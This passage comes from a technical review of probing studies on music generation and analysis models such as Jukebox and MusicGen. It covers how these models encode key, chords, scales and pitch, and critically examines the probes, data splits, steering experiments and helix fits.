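| Older tagging network | 160 | 13.1 | 89.7 | 36.4 | 75.9 |
| MusiCNN, a newer tagging network | 4,194 | 12.8 | 90.6 | 38.3 | 79.0 |
| CLMR | 512 | 14.9 | 89.4 | 36.1 | 68.6 |
| Jukebox, layer 36 | 4,800 | 66.7 | 91.5 | 41.4 | 79.7 |
| Best specialised system at the time | – | 79.6 | 92.0 | 38.4 | 82.1 |

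All the scores are out of 100. The specialised system with 79.6 on key was rekordbox, a commercial program for DJs.

### Reading the key score

For a recording in A major, the answer "A major" gets 1 point. "E major", whose centre is a fifth higher and which shares six of its seven notes with A major, gets 0.5. The relative minor, F♯ minor, gets 0.3; the parallel minor, A minor, gets 0.2; and any other answer gets 0. The score is the average over recordings, multiplied by 100.

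A score of 66.7 could therefore mean that the probe named the exact key of anywhere from 33.4% of the recordings, if every wrong answer was a fifth off, to 66.7%, if every wrong answer earned nothing. *Masked Contrastive Pre-Training Improves Music Audio Key Detection* (Yonay, Hammond and Yang, 2026) breaks down the answers of six systems on the same test set, and their share of exact answers was between 4 and 14 points below the weighted score. If Jukebox's probe resembled these systems, it named the exact key of 53% to 63% of the recordings.

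KeyFinder, an older program that compares the energy in each pitch class with a template for each key, had the largest gap between its score and its share of exactly right answers. It scored 59.3, but only 45.4% of its answers were exactly right, and another 20.7% were a fifth off. A method that mostly counts notes should make this mistake often, because keys a fifth apart differ in just one note. Castellon and colleagues didn't publish this breakdown for Jukebox. It would have helped to show whether Jukebox's activations contain more information than a good count of notes.

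### What the key result supports

Jukebox beat chroma by 10.2 points. The test set has 604 recordings, so the standard error of each score is at most 2 points, and the lead is unlikely to be due to chance in which recordings were included. Part of the lead may still come from the Jukebox probe's much larger input.

The tagging networks classified genre almost as well as Jukebox, yet on key they scored below the 15.0 earned by always answering "F minor". Training a network on a lot of music is therefore not enough to make key decodable. Castellon and colleagues suggested that the tagging networks failed because none of their training tags concerned key. But they acknowledged that the networks also differed from Jukebox in architecture, size and training data, so the comparison can't establish that the training task was the cause.

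A score near 15 can also mean that the probe failed to learn from usable features. In *Layer-wise Investigation of Large-Scale Self-Supervised Music Representation Models*, Zhou, Zhou and Chen (2025) gave an MLP probe chroma plus the energy in 80 frequency bands. The probe scored 15.0 on the same dance-music key task where Castellon and colleagues had scored 56.5 with chroma alone. Adding features cannot remove information, so the probe must have missed the key information, or the averaging or scaling of the features hid it. This explanation is less likely for the tagging networks, because the 216 configurations included several learning rates and an option to put all features on the same scale.

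CLMR's key score has a more specific explanation. Its training transposed recordings, among other changes, and rewarded the model for giving the original and the transposed copy similar vectors, so a model that did this well would learn to ignore key. Myna, a later contrastive model, was trained by hiding random parts of the spectrogram instead, without changing the pitch. Yonay and colleagues fitted a linear probe to Myna's 384 numbers and reached 73.0, higher than Jukebox, although Myna has only 22 million parameters. They also transposed the probe's training clips to get more examples, a step Castellon and colleagues did not describe, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

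Key becomes linearly decodable in Myna, which is trained only to tell recordings apart and cannot generate music, so finding key in a generator such as Jukebox is weak evidence that generation requires it. Jukebox's key score shows that key is more accessible in its middle layer than in averaged chroma, but it does not show whether the layers above use that information to choose the next token.

### Dance music, genre labels and artists

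All the recordings in the key task are electronic dance music, and each has a single key label. At test time Castellon and colleagues combined the predictions for each recording's windows into one answer. The result therefore provides little evidence about music that changes key, such as a sonata movement, and it may not hold for genres with less regular bass and drums.

Jukebox also received genre and artist labels as inputs during training. In early trials, Castellon and colleagues found that supplying the true labels during extraction made little difference to the probes. But the labels had already shaped the model's weights, so Jukebox may have learned to separate genres and artists more sharply than it would have from audio alone. Castellon and colleagues therefore warned against calling its features unsupervised, especially for genre tasks.

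A genre shortcut is unlikely to explain much of Jukebox's result on key. If genre or production style predicted key in these tracks, a probe on MusiCNN's features, which support 79.0% accuracy on genre, should have done better than always guessing the same key. A probe on MFCCs, which describe timbre, should have done better too, but neither did. Jukebox's activations could still allow a finer shortcut that the other features don't, such as one based on individual artists.

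Splitting the data by artist only partly prevents the probe from scoring well by recognising artists. Castellon and colleagues kept the artists in the training and validation sets separate, so recognising artists would not have helped a configuration when they chose among the 216. The test recordings came from another collection, and the researchers did not say whether they had removed artists who also appear in the training data. Some overlap is plausible because both collections contain previews from Beatport, a download shop for dance music. Scoring the probe separately on test artists who are absent from the training data would show whether any overlap affected the result. Different artists in the same scene may also use the same synthesiser presets, which a split by artist cannot control for.

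Genre classification gives an idea of how much a split can matter. Castellon and Donahue (2021) released code with their study, including a short example that classifies genre from Jukebox's activations. The example scores 92.5% using ten random splits of the GTZAN collection. The study itself reports 79.7% on a split that corrects for known faults in GTZAN. Leakage between training and test clips may not explain the whole 12.8-point difference, because the example also uses a different type of classifier and roughly twice as many training clips.

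### Tags and instrumentation

The tags in MagnaTagATune cover genre, mood and speed, but they lean towards instruments, such as "violin". Castellon and colleagues used the 50 most common tags. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random clip with a given tag higher than a random clip without it. Here it is averaged over the tags and given as a percentage, so guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100.

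Jukebox's 91.5 is only modestly above the 85.8 that MFCCs reach with 120 hand-designed numbers. Measured from the guessing level of 50, this plain description of timbre gets 86% of the way to Jukebox's score. MusiCNN scores within a point of Jukebox. Average precision, which depends more on the clips ranked at the top for each tag, separates the inputs better, with 41.4 for Jukebox, 38.3 for MusiCNN and 30.2 for MFCCs. Jukebox also surpassed the best earlier system on this measure.

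Every trained network in the comparison supports good tagging, as does a simple summary of the spectrum, whereas most of the trained networks failed on key. This suggests that many kinds of training make instrumentation easy to decode, but the tagging score averages over all 50 tags, not just those for instruments. Instruments in real recordings also correlate with genre, so a probe can assign "violin" correctly because a clip sounds like classical music. Jukebox's genre labels may have made this easier. Testing whether the activations identify the violin itself requires clips in which instrument and genre vary independently.

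### Why the middle layer did best

Castellon and colleagues fitted linear probes to layers from the whole depth of Jukebox and chose layer 36, as average performance on the four tasks was highest near the middle. They also tried combining layers sampled across the network, and selecting for each task the layers that were most informative together, but neither did better than layer 36 alone. Another advantage of layer 36 was that the first 36 layers fit on a single graphics card with 12 GB of memory.

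In a tagging network, the best features usually come from the last layers, where the activations are closest to the tags. A generator's last layer has to produce scores for the next token, which in Jukebox covers only about 3 milliseconds of sound, and its first layers are still close to the current token. Properties that last many seconds, such as genre or mood, may therefore be easiest to read from the layers in between. Castellon and colleagues pointed to the same pattern in language models for text but did not test this explanation.

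In *What Makes a Good Layer?*, Kanatas, Kong and colleagues (2026) found large differences between tasks, which an average over four tasks can hide. They fitted MLP probes with 512 hidden units to the layers of twelve models, not including Jukebox, on tasks that included key, chords, pitch, beat tracking, instrument family, genre and tags. Five of the models were generators, namely the three sizes of MusicGen and two sizes of YuE, which generates songs from lyrics. The other seven were trained only for analysis. Five of these were masked models, which learned by predicting hidden parts of a recording, and two were contrastive.

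| Models | Key, chords and pitch | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Generators: MusicGen, YuE | Towards the deepest layers | Mostly in a band at middle depth, narrower in larger models |
| Analysis only, masked | About 30% of the way up | Genre, tags and emotion at about 53%, beats at about 64% |
| Analysis only, contrastive | Earlier than the other tasks | Near the last layers |

In generators, probing the middle layer works well for genre but often poorly for key. Across all tasks, Kanatas and colleagues found that the middle layer scored 3.4 points below the best single layer in generators and 1.0 below it in masked models. The last layer was worse, at 6.3 and 3.5 points below. These gaps are somewhat too large because the best layer was chosen after seeing the results.

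If Jukebox resembles MusicGen and YuE, a deeper layer would have given a key score above 66.7. But Castellon and colleagues also tried selecting a layer separately for each task, with deep layers available for key, and reported no benefit over the middle layer, so using the middle layer probably lowered the key score only slightly. Or Jukebox may differ from the newer generators. The evidence for late key information is stronger for Aria, where Silberschein and colleagues found that linear probes decoded the mode best at layers 8 and 9, while accuracy for the full key rose steeply only from layer 10 and reached 65.5% by layer 15. Wei and colleagues' results on synthetic clips also varied with layer and model size.

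Again using MLP probes, Zhou and colleagues found a different pattern in MusicFM and MuQ, two 12-layer masked models trained only for analysis. Pitch was easiest to decode at layer 1 in MusicFM and layer 2 in MuQ, instruments at layer 3 in both, key at layers 3 and 5, and genre at layers 5 and 6. They described this as a progression from acoustic to semantic information. When they let a probe learn how to weight all the layers, the layer with the most weight was often not the best one. For instruments in MuQ, the probe gave layer 11 the most weight, but layer 3 alone scored 79.7%, against 77.9% for the weighted sum.

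The difference may come from the input. MusicFM and MuQ receive a spectrogram, in which frequencies are arranged in order and a held note appears as a line. MusicGen receives codec tokens, whose numbering has no musical meaning, and must eventually output tokens that produce definite pitches. This could make pitch information accessible early in MusicFM and MuQ and late in MusicGen. No experiment has tested this, and Kanatas and colleagues cautioned that training task, data, architecture and size all vary together across their models. Whatever the cause, a layer that works for key in MuQ is a poor guide to which layer to probe in MusicGen.

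### Finding layers without key labels

Kanatas and colleagues also looked for ways to pick a layer without labelled data. The most consistent measure for non-tonal tasks was intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of variables needed to describe how the activations vary. Its rank correlation with probe performance across layers averaged 0.76. It failed for key, chords and pitch, as did every other standard measure they tried, so they built a new measure based on transposition.

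Their method fits a linear map from a layer's activations, followed by a softmax, to twelve numbers *p₀* to *p₁₁*, one for each possible key signature. No clip has a key label. The twelve numbers are combined into a single point in the plane,

z = Σₙ pₙ e^(−2πi · 7n/12).

The factor 7 arranges the key signatures in a circle where neighbours are a fifth apart. If transposing a clip up by *k* semitones shifts the twelve numbers by *k* places, z turns by −2π · 7k/12, or 210 degrees clockwise per semitone. Moving from C major to G major (k = 7) turns z by 1,470 degrees, or four full turns plus 30 degrees. Moving to C♯ major (k = 1), which shares only two notes with C major, leaves z 150 degrees away. Training adjusts the map so that each clip and its transposed copy differ by the correct angle. The layer's score is 1 − d/2, where *d* is the typical distance on held-out clips between the observed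 and correct rotations, both taken as points on the unit circle.

Within each model, this score correlated with performance on key detection (average rank correlation 0.83) and pitch classification (0.87). The three highest-scoring layers were enough to come within 0.8 points of the best key detection result. Because relative keys share a signature, the method does not require a layer to distinguish A major from F♯ minor, as a full key probe must. It does require a linear map to recover how a clip has been transposed, so its correlation with key detection suggests that the MLP probes relied at least partly on linearly decodable information to identify key.

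## SynTheory: notes, intervals, chords and progressions in Jukebox and MusicGen

Wei and colleagues synthesised clips in which one musical property varies and nearly everything else stays fixed, to avoid the confounds of recorded music. They compared the resulting dataset, SynTheory, to ear training, where music students practise recognising an interval or chord on its own before picking it out of a piece.

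Synthesis also gives exact labels, because the program chooses the notes in every clip. The program can also produce the same number of clips for every class. Human annotations of harmony, by contrast, often need correction. In one collection of annotated songs that Wei and colleagues examined, 17,980 of 26,175 excerpts (68.7%) needed better alignment between the annotations and the audio.

### What the clips contain

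The five pitch-related sets use the same 92 instruments. Wei and colleagues took these from the 128 in the MIDI standard, leaving out sound effects, such as gunshots, and instruments with an unstable pitch. Each set combines every instrument with every note pattern.

| Set | What varies besides the instrument | Note patterns | Clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 12 pitch classes, 9 octaves | 108 | 9,936 |
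| Intervals | 12 roots, 12 sizes, 3 ways of playing | 432 | 39,744 |
| Scales | 7 types, 12 roots, up or down | 168 | 15,456 |
| Chords | 12 roots, 4 qualities, 3 inversions | 144 | 13,248 |
| Progressions | 19 progressions, 12 keys | 228 | 20,976 |

An interval is the distance between two notes, which the synthesiser plays either together or one after the other, going up or down. The seven scale types are the scales produced by playing the white keys of a piano starting from each of the seven notes in turn. They include the major scale, which starts from C, and the natural minor scale, which starts from A. A chord's inversion determines which of its notes is lowest, and each progression in this dataset is a series of four chords. Two further sets consist of click tracks, one varying tempo (4,025 clips) and the other varying metre (1,200 clips).

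Wei and colleagues ran four seconds of each clip through Jukebox and the three sizes of MusicGen and trained a separate probe for each concept on the averaged activations. The paper describes both linear and MLP probes, but all its scores for the transformer models come from the 512-unit MLP.

Wei and colleagues probed the transformers differently from the hand-designed features. For the features and for MusicGen's codec, they searched 216 probe settings per concept, half of them linear. For the transformers, they used a single setting, chosen by a search at one fixed layer, and then took the best of the 24, 48 or 72 layers for each concept. It is hard to tell whether tuning the probe helped the features more than choosing the layer helped the transformers.

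### Scores close to those of hand-designed features

The combined features in the last row are chroma, MFCCs and a mel spectrogram, which gives the energy in frequency bands spaced roughly to match how people perceive pitch. The average in the last column also includes tempo and metre.

| Input to the probe | Notes | Intervals | Scales | Chord quality | Progressions | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
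| Random guessing | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.143 | 0.250 | 0.053 | – |
| Jukebox | 0.951 | 0.995 | 0.978 | 0.997 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| MusicGen small | 0.897 | 0.995 | 0.949 | 0.990 | 0.942 | 0.950 |
| MusicGen medium | 0.851 | 0.983 | 0.863 | 0.989 | 0.870 | 0.914 |
| MusicGen large | 0.866 | 0.972 | 0.905 | 0.989 | 0.901 | 0.929 |
| MusicGen codec | 0.729 | 0.965 | 0.383 | 0.879 | 0.330 | 0.701 |
| Chroma | 0.954 | 0.820 | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.869 | 0.878 |
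| Combined features | 0.941 | 0.997 | 0.972 | 0.992 | 0.868 | 0.936 |

Jukebox has the best average, and small MusicGen comes second, slightly ahead of the combined features. That lead comes from the rhythm sets. On the five sets in the table, small MusicGen and the combined features are nearly tied, averaging 0.955 and 0.954, while Jukebox averages 0.978.

Many scores are too close to 1 to distinguish between the inputs. On chord quality, the mel spectrogram scores 0.988, within 0.01 of every transformer, so a high score on this task is little evidence that training taught the models anything about chords. Wei and colleagues concluded that the field needs harder tests, such as recognising a progression in clips whose tempo also varies.

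Single notes leave more room for scores to differ. Chroma scores 0.954 on them, higher than every size of MusicGen, the best of which scores 0.897. With about 1,490 test notes, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Wei and colleagues suggested that MusicGen does worse on single notes because isolated notes are less prominent in real music than intervals, scales and chords.

Another possible explanation is the range of the notes. The scales and chords stay near middle C, while the notes span nine octaves. The file names in the dataset's online card, *syntheory* by meganwei, number the notes from 0 to 107. If these are standard MIDI numbers, the lowest octave has fundamental frequencies of about 8 to 15 Hz, which are below the range of human hearing and rare in the recordings MusicGen was trained on. The card also lists the 88 silent clips. The music box, trumpet and oboe have no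 sound in the lowest octave, the oboe has none in the next two, and the baritone saxophone has none for the top 28 notes. Wei and colleagues counted only 36 silent clips in the conference version of the paper. A separate score for each octave would show whether MusicGen fails mainly at the extremes, but the paper gives only the overall figure.

Chroma falls well behind on only one set in the table, intervals, where it scores 0.820. This is probably because chroma discards the octave. From C up to F is a perfect fourth, and from F up to C is a perfect fifth, but both put their energy mainly at C and F, so a chroma probe has to rely on fainter clues such as overtones to tell them apart. Wei and colleagues described chroma as weaker on tasks in which the harmony changes over time, and they included both intervals and progressions in that group. Change over time probably doesn't explain the low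 interval score, because they summarised the mel spectrogram over time in the same way and it scored 0.995.

### Chord order in averaged activations

On progressions, MusicGen's codec scored 0.330 and its small transformer 0.942, a wider gap than on any other set. The progressions in the dataset help explain this gap. Roman numerals show which scale step a chord is built on, with uppercase for major chords and lowercase for minor ones, so I–V–vi–IV in C major is C, G, A minor, F. Six of the ten major-key progressions use exactly the chords I, IV, V and vi, in different orders. Two of the nine minor-key progressions use the same chords under different numerals. For example, i–VI–III–VII in A minor is A minor, F, C, G.

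A probe given only the chords in a clip and how often each occurred, without their order, would have to guess among these eight progressions. Even with perfect answers on the other eleven, it would score 12/19, or 63%. A probe on the codec's averaged output is in roughly this position, because the codec mostly encodes short stretches of sound separately. Its actual score is lower, perhaps because the codec's vectors have only 128 dimensions.

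Averaging a transformer's activations over a clip can preserve chord order, because each activation may reflect earlier positions. The progressions I–IV–vi–V and I–vi–IV–V contain the same chords, but V follows vi in the first and IV in the second. If the activations during the V chord reflect the chord before it, the two clips have different averages, and a probe can distinguish them.

Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence that MusicGen's activations reflect earlier chords in *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines*. They repeated the SynTheory tasks on large MusicGen with a different non-linear probe, a recursive feature machine. It fits a flexible regression to the activations, measures which directions in activation space affect the prediction most, stretches the activations along those directions and fits again, for 15 rounds.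 This probe identified 81.1% of progressions using only the activation at the last position of each clip. That position directly covers a fraction of a second, so at most one or two chords. A probe given only whether the last chord was major or minor would get about 2 in 19 right, so the activation must contain information about earlier chords.

An untrained transformer might also pass on some of this information. Without an untrained baseline, the increase from 0.330 to 0.942 shows what a transformer's access to context adds, but not how much of that MusicGen learned.

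The codec is also a weak reference point, because the probe got only its plain average, without the measures of change over time that Wei and colleagues added to the hand-designed features. One of these is the mean difference between successive frames, which depends only on the two ends of the clip, since everything in between cancels:

(1/(T − 1)) Σ_t (x_{t+1} − x_t) = (x_T − x_1)/(T − 1).

Here x_t is the feature vector at frame *t* and T is the number of frames. This term alone distinguishes many progressions that share the same chords, such as I–V–vi–IV and vi–IV–I–V, and helps explain how chroma reached 0.869. Small MusicGen beats chroma by 7 points and large MusicGen by 3, while medium MusicGen, at 0.870, is about level with it. A fairer test of the codec would add the same terms to its average.

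A probe on MFCCs scores 0.872 on progressions, slightly more than one on medium MusicGen, although it identifies the pitch class of only 46.7% of single notes. The progression score is surprisingly high for features that mainly describe timbre. However, the set has only 228 chord sequences, all from one soundfont, so a probe can learn how each sequence affects the spectrum without learning to recognize progressions in general.

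Two of the 19 classes contain the same chords in the same order. For example, A minor, F, C, G is vi–IV–I–V in C major and i–VI–III–VII in A minor, and the same overlap occurs in every other key. Only the octave or spacing of the chords could distinguish such clips. If those were identical too, a probe could separate the two classes only by chance, and its accuracy could not stay much above 18/19, or 94.7%. Jukebox's probe reached 97.1%, so it must sometimes have used the octave or spacing, which is not part of the progression.

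### Model size and layer

Small MusicGen scored higher than large MusicGen on all seven concepts, by about 4 points on scales and progressions and 3 on notes. This is surprising because Copet and colleagues found that larger versions produce better music and follow text prompts more closely. Wei and colleagues suggested that the small model may encode music theory more efficiently.

The choice of probe may partly explain why large MusicGen scored below small MusicGen on scales and progressions. With a recursive feature machine as the probe, Zhao and colleagues reached 0.956 on scales and 0.943 on progressions from large MusicGen, compared with 0.905 and 0.901 for the MLP. Those scores match or slightly exceed what the MLP got from small MusicGen (0.949 and 0.942), so the large model's activations contain more information about scales and progressions than the single MLP setting recovered.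 On notes, the new probe scored lower than the MLP (0.850 against 0.866). Zhao and colleagues applied their probe only to the large model, so it is unknown whether small MusicGen would still score higher if both were tested with it. Kanatas and colleagues cite a similar problem in speech research, where the ranking of frozen models can change with the architecture of the classifier trained on their outputs.

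Vector width alone doesn't explain the ranking either. An MLP on large MusicGen has twice as many input weights as one on small MusicGen, so it could overfit more easily. But medium MusicGen scored below large, and Jukebox, which has the widest vectors, scored highest.

In small MusicGen, the mean score across the seven concepts is high at every layer. In medium and large MusicGen, it falls steeply over the first layers, then climbs gradually and declines slightly near the end. Information that becomes decodable later must have survived the early layers in a form that the probe could not use once the activations were averaged, so the fall need not mean that those layers destroy information.

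Averaging over concepts also hides which layers are best for decoding each one. For notes, Zhao and colleagues got their best result from layer 37 of the 48 in large MusicGen. This agrees with Kanatas and colleagues' finding, on other data, that key, chords and pitch are easiest to decode towards the deepest layers of generators.

### Linear probes on the same clips

Zhao and colleagues also trained linear probes on large MusicGen, which allows a comparison with the MLP on the same model and dataset.

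| Probe on large MusicGen | Notes | Intervals | Scales | Chord quality | Progressions | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.761 | 0.618 | 0.158 | 0.834 | 0.725 | 0.685 |
| MLP of Wei and colleagues | 0.866 | 0.972 | 0.905 | 0.989 | 0.901 | 0.929 |
| Recursive feature machine, averaged activations | 0.850 | 0.975 | 0.956 | 0.984 | 0.943 | 0.942 |
| Recursive feature machine, last position only | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.546 | 0.866 | 0.811 | 0.776 |

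The linear probe is clearly less accurate than the MLP on every set in the table. Without the hidden layer, accuracy drops by about 10 points for pitch class, 35 for intervals and 75 for scales. On scales, the linear probe barely beats random guessing, at 0.158 against 0.143, so most of the MLP's success there depends on computation in the hidden layer.

Scale type is particularly hard for a linear probe to identify because it depends on how the notes relate to the root. C major and D Dorian, the scale from D on the white keys, contain the same seven pitch classes. If the averaged activation were just a sum of one vector for each note's pitch class, a linear probe would give all seven scale types the same average score over the twelve roots, because each type uses every pitch class equally often. An MLP can learn separate combinations of notes for different roots and give them the same label.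 Chord quality also depends on how notes relate to a root, but the linear probe still reached 0.834 on it.

The exact linear scores should be treated with caution. Zhao and colleagues left out logistic probes, the usual choice for classification, because some failed to converge. This can happen even when the fit is very good, because the weights of an unregularised logistic probe grow without limit if a linear probe can separate the training clips perfectly. A well-regularised logistic probe might score higher than the linear probes in the table, but it is unlikely to close a gap of 75 points. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025) mentions earlier work on MusicGen in which pitch and chord concepts also seemed not to be linearly separable without further intervention.

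The same table is relevant to the choice between averaging activations across positions and using only the last one. Zhao and colleagues credited averaging with capturing patterns over time, but they also listed as a limitation that it discards temporal order and therefore weakens the probes on scales and progressions. Their scores fit the first account better. With averaged activations, scales and progressions score higher than notes, and averaging improves scales by 41 points over the last position. A transformer can encode order at many positions, and averaging combines this information, whereas the last position has to hold everything in one vector.

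### Repeated patterns in training and test clips

The SynTheory scores also depend on how Wei and colleagues split the clips between training and testing. The paper describes no grouping by instrument, root or octave, and the public dataset doesn't show the split because it stores each set undivided. With a random split, each of the 228 chord sequences in the test set would also appear in training on about 64 other instruments, so a probe could memorise them individually, as it could the 108 single notes.

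Testing on unseen keys would rule this out. Such splits are easy to make because each clip is labelled with its root, its instrument and, for single notes, its octave. If a linear probe on small MusicGen kept a high score on progressions in unseen keys, the model's activations would have to represent the progression at least partly independently of key.

Choosing the held-out instruments at random would leave instruments similar to most of them in the training data. The dataset's Hugging Face page sorts the 92 instruments into 13 families, and several are nearly alike, such as the acoustic grand piano and the bright acoustic piano, or the first and second string ensembles. Holding out whole families, such as all eight brass instruments, would be a stricter test of whether the probe detects the chord or a familiar sound.

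A high score on notes also does not show how the activations arrange the twelve pitch classes relative to one another. *Do Music Foundation Models Embed Pitch in Helical Structure?* (2026) investigates this arrangement by looking for a helix.

### Real music and steering

Wei and colleagues acknowledged that synthetic clips cannot replace real music. Zhao and colleagues applied their probe, again using large MusicGen, to MusicBench, a collection of real music labeled for notes, key and tempo. The probe classified notes correctly in 75.3% of clips and key in 67.5%. The labels and data differ too much to compare these results directly with the 85.0% on synthetic notes, but they show that notes and key remain decodable when instruments and rhythm vary freely. Real music also brings back the confounds that SynTheory was designed to remove.

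Zhao and colleagues then used directions from their SynTheory probes to steer the large MusicGen model, adding them to the residual stream while it generated music. They generated 250 clips for each pitch class. A probe identified the intended pitch class in 23.1% of clips at the weakest steering strength and 82.4% at the strongest. They also measured chroma on the finished audio, because a probe trained on MusicGen's activations might respond to the added vector more than to the sound. The intended pitch class had the most energy in 18.5% of clips at the weakest strength and 66.5% at the strongest, compared with 36.0% when they only named the note in the text prompt.

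Steering had little effect on scales, even though the probe decodes them better than notes, with 95.6% accuracy. Steering raised the share of clips with the intended scale only from 15.4% to 17.6%, compared with 14.3% for random guessing. For progressions, the share rose from 7.0% to 11.4%, compared with 5.3% for guessing. Decoding accuracy with a non-linear probe was therefore a poor guide to which concepts a single direction could control. MusicGen may still use scales when it generates. If it represents a scale as a relation between the scale's notes and a root, adding the same vector in every key would be the wrong way to change it.

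## Pitch as a helix in Jukebox and MusicGen

The idea that pitch forms a helix comes from research on human hearing. Shepard (1982), in *Geometrical approximations to the structure of musical pitch*, pointed out that a straight scale from low to high explains why tones close in frequency sound similar, but not why people hear stronger relations at certain intervals, such as the octave. A helix that rises steadily with pitch and completes one turn per octave accounts for both. Its height gives the register and its angle gives the pitch class. Acoustics Today (2010) traces the idea back at least to Drobisch in the mid-nineteenth century.

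On a helix with radius *r* that climbs by *a* per semitone, the note *p* semitones above the start lies at (r cos 30°p, r sin 30°p, ap). The distance between two notes *d* semitones apart is

√(4r² sin²(15°d) + a²d²).

With r = 1 and a = 0.1, this gives distances of 0.53 for one semitone, 2.09 for six semitones and 1.20 for an octave. The A at 220 Hz is therefore closer to the A at 440 Hz than to the D♯ halfway between them. On a straight scale, it would be twice as far from the higher A as from the D♯.

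### Why accuracy doesn't reveal the shape

Leave out the height and place the twelve pitch classes on a circle, with C at 0°, C♯ at 30°, D at 60° and so on. The activation for a note at angle θ is then (cos θ, sin θ). Give a linear probe the weights (cos θ_c, sin θ_c) for class *c*, with no constant term. Its score for that class is

cos θ cos θ_c + sin θ sin θ_c = cos(θ − θ_c).

When the note is a C, the class C scores 1, its neighbours B and C♯ each score 0.866, and F♯, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1. The correct class always scores highest, so a linear probe can separate all twelve classes perfectly using only two numbers.

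A single linear regression trained to predict the class number, from 0 for C to 11 for B, fails on the same activations. The best fit is ŷ = 5.5 − cos θ − 3.73 sin θ, with an R² of 0.63. It predicts 4.5 for both C (0) and F (5), and 6.5 for both F♯ (6) and B (11). Other weights have the same problem, because any weighted sum of cos θ and sin θ is a single wave that passes through every value between its extremes twice per turn. Two regressions, one predicting cos θ_c and the other sin θ_c, would fit perfectly. A researcher who tried only the class number might wrongly conclude that the model encodes pitch class poorly.

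The classifier would also score 100% if each pitch class had its own axis and all twelve were equally far apart. If most of the probe's errors were a semitone off, that would suggest a noisy circle, but a straight scale would produce many such errors too. Finding the shape therefore requires looking at the positions of the notes.

### Fitting a helix to the activations

In *Do Music Foundation Models Embed Pitch in Helical Structure?* (2026), Yagi, Takamichi and colleagues used 36 notes from each of the 92 instruments in SynTheory's notes set, covering three octaves from the C below middle C. They ran every note through Jukebox and the large MusicGen model and averaged the activations over time, which gave 36 vectors per instrument at each layer.

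They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. They kept the first five components and tried all ten ways of choosing three of them. In each three-dimensional projection, they fitted the curve

y(p) = h(p) c + r(p) (cos θ(p) u + sin θ(p) v),

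where *p* is the note's number, *c* is the axis of the helix, and *u* and *v* span the plane in which it turns. Height *h*, radius *r* and angle θ are all linear functions of *p*. The helix can therefore widen or narrow like a cone, and the fit also chooses how fast it turns.

The score, called Helicality, is the inverse of the mean squared distance between the notes and the curve. Yagi and colleagues kept the best of the ten projections at each layer and the best layer for each instrument. They adapted the measure from *Helicality* (Sridhar and Lostanlen, 2020), which applied it to frequency bands in audio spectra. The earlier version averaged points an octave apart before fitting a circle, which fixed the turn at one octave. Instrument recordings scored 0.54, speech 0.30 and drum hits 0.28, but these scores are on a different scale from those for Jukebox.

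Yagi and colleagues obtained an average score of 0.371 from 100 sets of random points, and all 92 instruments scored above that on Jukebox. The instruments' mean score was 2.28 for Jukebox and 1.16 for MusicGen. Instruments that scored high on one model tended to score high on the other, with a correlation of 0.59.

These scores are easier to interpret as a share of variance. *音楽基盤モデルにおける音響特徴と内在音高螺旋の関係* (八木, 高道 and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same group on Jukebox alone, describes standardising the features before the fit. If that gives each of the three coordinates a variance of 1, a curve that explains none of the variance has an error of 3 and a Helicality of 0.33.

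| Notes | Helicality | Mean squared error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond organ, Jukebox (highest) | 9.410 | 0.11 | 96% |
| Mean score, Jukebox | 2.28 | 0.44 | 85% |
| Mean score, MusicGen | 1.16 | 0.86 | 71% |
| Ocarina, Jukebox (lowest) | 0.812 | 1.23 | 59% |
| One coordinate rises steadily, no circle | 0.5 | 2.00 | 33% |
| Random points | 0.371 | 2.70 | 10% |

The second row from the bottom is a hypothetical case in which one component increases linearly with pitch and the other two are noise. The axis of the helix can then follow the first component exactly, which gives a score of 0.5. Yagi and colleagues counted any instrument scoring above 0.371 as showing a helical structure, so this case would pass even though it contains no helix.

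Standardising also gives low-variance and high-variance components equal weight. Helicality therefore measures how well a helix fits three chosen components, but gives little information about how much of the model's total response to pitch those components capture.

### Ten projections and 72 layers

The comparison also favors the instruments over the random baseline, because each instrument's score is the best of ten projections at each of up to 72 layers, while the random points were three-dimensional from the start and offered no such choice. This probably makes little difference. If the reported spread of 0.014 is a standard deviation, the best of 720 independent random scores would be only about 0.42, well below the ocarina's 0.812.

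Shuffling the order of the 36 notes and repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of projection and layer, would give a proper baseline. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) includes a similar control for helices that represent numbers in language models. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not have the causal effect on the model's answers that the correctly ordered one had. The same paper checks for overfitting by fitting the helix to 80% of the numbers and testing it on the other 20%. For pitch, one could fit the helix to two octaves and predict where the notes of the third octave lie.

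### One turn or two per octave

Yagi and colleagues restricted the fit to between 4 and 12 semitones per turn. One turn per octave, or 12 semitones, is at the edge of this range, so the fit could settle near 12 even for an instrument whose notes turned more slowly, say once every 15 semitones. But the restriction can't explain every result. In the companion paper, the 45 instruments with a Helicality of at least 2 all turned approximately once or twice per octave, and two turns per octave means 6 semitones per turn, well inside the range.

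The electric clean guitar had the second-highest score on Jukebox, 6.054, and its helix turned twice per octave. C and F♯ therefore have the same angle, whereas the helix in psychology puts them on opposite sides of the pitch-class circle. The guitar's helix is still compatible with octave equivalence, because a pattern that repeats every octave can contain waves with periods of 12, 6, 4 and 3 semitones, among others. But its angle alone can't identify the pitch class. The guitar's activations might also contain a one-turn circle in other components, but a method that keeps only the best projection would not report it.

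The restriction is easy to test by fixing the length of one turn of the helix at each value from 3 to 40 semitones and comparing the errors. If the activations repeat every octave, the error should drop at 12 and its divisors but not at 7, 9 or 11.

### Smooth data and oscillating components

Principal components can oscillate even when nothing in the data does. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss Shinn's (2023) demonstration of this with signals that are smooth or shifted in time. Such components often form meaningful-looking shapes when plotted against one another. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a simple example in which shifted copies of a single bump produce wave-like components.

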